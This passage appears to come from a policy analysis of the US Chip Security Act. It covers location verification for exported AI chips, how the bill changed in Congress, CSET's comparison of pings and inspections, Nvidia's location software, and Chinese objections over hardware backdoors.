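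Location verification would not need to be secret. It would apply to every chip of a given type, and each chip would identify itself with its own key. An owner could still disconnect a chip, but the missing replies would be a reason to ask the registered buyer where it was.

### The bill's progress through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate and House in May 2025. The original bill would have required location verification on exported AI chips within six months of becoming law.

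In August 2025 Huizenga prepared a version for that year's defence bill. This draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), extended the deadline to a year. It was unfinished, since it still contained a drafter's question about what record exporters would have to help maintain. Congress did not enact it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. Huizenga then turned it into an amendment, dated 28 June, to the next defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators then had to agree on a single text.

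They needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he first signalled his support on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed. The Chip Security Act would go into the defence bill with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

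As of 4 December the final text was due within days, and it does not appear to have come out by the 5th. The latest detailed version of the tracking requirement is therefore Huizenga's June amendment, which the negotiators may have changed.

### How the requirements changed

| | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country of concern |
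| Accepted methods | Site inspections, certification by American companies, pings, or another reliable way to locate the chip | The same, plus certification by other organisations that Commerce trusts, and other ways to show that a chip has not been diverted |
| First deadline | Requirement in force within one year | Report within 210 days, proposed rules within 270 days, requirement and final rules within one year |
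| Reporting problems | Exporters must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to clear a chip |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require any it identifies | Commerce may require those it considers appropriate |

Under either text, an exporter might not have to put anything in the chip. An inspector could visit the data centre and count the chips, or an American cloud company could certify that it still had all its chips, if it showed that it had kept continuous and secure control of them. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would also let the Commerce Department set different requirements for different regions and companies.

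This flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with, but the bill's effect will depend on what the department requires. A rule requiring pings from every chip in Southeast Asia would be a substantial tracing control. If the department accepted annual certificates from most companies, the law might add little to the paperwork that smugglers already get past.

The wording also weakened between March and June. The committee's version required checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires them only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress. An administration that disliked the law could therefore limit the checks by recommending very little. It could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed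 quantitative analysis to do so.

If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, the first report would be due in July 2027, proposed rules in September and final rules in December. The department would then have until December 2028 to assess possible improvements, and up to two more years to require them. Stronger protection against tampering might therefore not be mandatory until the end of 2030.

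Until then, the checks could use only techniques that were feasible when the bill became law, and the bill does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware. Pings would rely on the chips' existing security features, which a determined owner with a good laboratory might defeat.

The June amendment requires the department to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. No reliable public estimate exists, and this cost would be one of the most useful things to know about any control on AI chips. The department could put its estimates in a classified annex, which might be sensible but would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether the checks were worth having.

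### The CSET study

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examined five categories of method, and only physical inspections and pings met all four of its criteria. The methods that fell short included satellite positioning and estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in October 2026 that the researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with pings. They modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect in each scenario. Inspections never detected more chips per dollar than pings.

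Pings have a large cost advantage over inspections because sending another signal costs almost nothing, while every inspection needs a person on site. The think tank IAPS expects a software version to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. If it detected only 1% of 450,000 smuggled chips, that would be 4,500 chips at about $220 each. An inspection that cost $5,000 would have to find about 23 diverted chips to match that. This is a rough calculation. The 1% and the $5,000 are invented, and it leaves out what chip owners would spend on compliance and what officials would spend on following up alerts.

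The 10 million scenarios show that CSET's result doesn't depend on one particular set of assumptions. But they all come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence. No country has yet required pings from unwilling owners, so the researchers had no record of how often the method succeeds against smugglers.

CSET also says that pings have serious limitations. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but someone could move a chip to another building in the same city undetected. CSET therefore recommends supplementing pings with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

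CSET also does not expect any method to end smuggling. It thinks location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading the checks. Some smugglers might give up because of the cost, but CSET thinks it is impossible to know how many.

CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria. The bill is more permissive because it would accept company certification, which isn't one of the two methods that met them. Certification is fairly trustworthy when it comes from an American cloud company that runs its own data centre, because the company has much to lose from a false certificate. Certificates for chips that a little-known reseller has sold to somebody else would deserve much less trust.

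### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors argue that the United States shouldn't export advanced chips unless it can be confident they won't reach the Chinese military. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Representative Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said AI chips were shaping the fighting in Iran and Ukraine as well as decisions about nuclear weapons. Huizenga presented the bill as an extension of the best security practices companies already follow. He also said it supported the Trump administration's AI plan and took account of industry feedback.

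Some Democrats want the same thing for different reasons. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts believes that Nvidia put profit ahead of national security and that the administration let it. She supports all three chip measures and told the press that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Faisal.

Sponsors also hope that tracking will make exports easier. According to the 2025 draft, checks could let more foreign partners receive larger shipments with fewer delays. Under the 2026 text, the Commerce Department would consider whether it could relax export controls for countries that receive chips with the new checks. If it did, buyers would get something in return for accepting tracking, unlike buyers of most of the devices described earlier.

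One seller has already shown interest in such a bargain. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, has honest customers who face delays under the November 2026 export rules. Richard Rudometkin, its vice president of global sales, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use Nvidia's location software would help the company get approval, "we're going to do it". The 2025 draft directed the Commerce Department to develop faster licensing for chips that included later improvements, but the June 2026 text doesn't mention faster licensing. If the department adds location checks and keeps every existing restriction, honest buyers will just have another requirement to meet.

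Companies that sell tracking services have a more direct interest. Start-ups such as Lucid Computing, which offers location verification for AI chips, would gain customers if the law required it. That is a reason to have somebody else test their products, though it doesn't make their technical claims wrong. They would also have to compete with Nvidia, which gives its software away. Their best argument may be their independence from Nvidia, since a regulator might not want to rely entirely on the company that profits from the chips.

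Location checks would solve only part of the problem the senators describe. At the December hearing, Scott complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass a location check. Congress is addressing remote access in a separate part of the package.

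### Objections to the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". They are less new now that Nvidia's location software covers more than 100,000 chips, but they are still largely untested. The companies using the software chose to install it, so it has had little testing against owners who want to falsify a chip's location. The bill requires only techniques that are already feasible, and it accepts inspections as an alternative to pings. Regulators could still write a rule that was too expensive or raised too many false alarms, but the bill does not require them to.

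Representative Foster says Nvidia privately told him that it could meet the requirements. His account, which Newsroom America summarised on 12 November 2026, rests only on his word, and he supports the bill. The account became easier to believe on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require some customers to use its location software. The company would be unlikely to do this if it thought the method unworkable.

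Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text refers to "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A dishonest operator who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. In the Malaysian case described earlier, the smuggler installed 2,400 chips for the inspectors and shipped them to China afterwards. An unannounced second visit might have exposed the scheme. The Commerce Department could require surprise inspections in its rules, since nothing in the bill prevents them.

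Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long given how fast AI is advancing, and suspects that the industry association got them extended. She offers no evidence of the association's role. There are also legitimate reasons for a longer deadline, since a hasty rule could interrupt legal exports or lock companies into a poor method. But the requirement applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so every month of delay adds to the chips abroad that the law may never cover.

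### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's optional 2025 location software, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers prove their chips' identity and location to BIS auditors. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners (*Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

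On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and said it had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

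The timing suggests that political pressure mattered. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips, for suspected smuggling. The press had revealed that Huang had a relationship with one of the company's former executives, and he was due to face questions in Congress the next day. Nvidia also had less business to lose in China by then. It had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the previous quarter.

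Whatever its motive, Nvidia is introducing a tracing control before Congress has required one. It can make the software a condition of sale, as film studios made copy protection a condition of their DVD licences. It has not given a start date or explained publicly what it will do if a customer stops reporting. The 100,000 chips already covered are only about as many as one leading developer might use to train a model, and they belong to customers who had little to hide.

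Nvidia could also reverse the policy when the pressure eases. A law would be harder to reverse and would cover Nvidia's competitors, so a chipmaker that tracked its products wouldn't lose sales to one that didn't. Nvidia may therefore have reason to accept legislation it once resisted.

### China's objections

The bill caused trouble for Nvidia in China before any chip had to comply with it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" (hidden ways to get into or control a device) in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain the risk and provide documents.

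Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. Five days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that they had no kill switches either and should never have them. A kill switch lets somebody disable a device remotely. Reber argued that hackers and hostile governments would try to take control of any such mechanism, and presented the Clipper chip as proof that building one in was a mistake.

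The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to raise doubts about an American product. Its reaction is weak evidence of how buyers in Japan or Brazil would respond. Still, the episode shows that merely proposing a control can damage trust, because a foreign government can point to the bill and ask what the manufacturer has already agreed to.

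China renewed its criticism a year later, in July 2026, when it denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The complaint covered the whole package, most of which would hurt China more than location checks would. Location checks mainly threaten a supply of chips that American law already prohibits.

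### How well the Clipper comparison fits

Clipper gave the American government a way to get the key to a user's calls. Location verification requires no such access, because the chip's private key can stay on the chip and the server needs only the matching public key to check the reply. Someone who broke into the server might learn roughly where a company's chips were, but could not use the public key to read the company's data or shut the chips down. An exporter that relied on inspections would not need a key at all.

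Reber's argument is much stronger against kill switches, which the bill does not direct the Commerce Department to require. He drew a similar distinction when people compared a kill switch to the feature that finds a lost phone, replying that optional software under the user's control was not a hardware backdoor. Fleet Intelligence was software of this kind in 2025. Some neoclouds must now install it, but it still only reports on chips and does not let Nvidia disable them.

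The comparison fits better for what a later government might do. The bill says that nothing in it should be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, which is weaker than banning kill switches. It also leaves the department's other powers untouched and requires officials to study ways of preventing unauthorised use, which could include locking. A cautious foreign buyer could reasonably see location checks as a first step towards stronger controls.

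But that buyer already has to trust Nvidia. The company signs the firmware that its chips accept, so even without the Chip Security Act, it could add a restriction in an update, or the American government could try to make it do so. The bill would add a legal process for requiring new controls and would probably make buyers think harder about a risk they had ignored.

The bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every AI chip it covers outside the United States. Clipper's critics worried about who would guard the database of keys, and this record raises the same question. It would reveal much less than recordings of private calls, but foreign intelligence agencies would want it, and so might the owners' competitors. The June text directs officials to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when they develop later improvements.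 It does not specify how they must protect the record itself, who else in government could see it, or when they would have to delete an entry.
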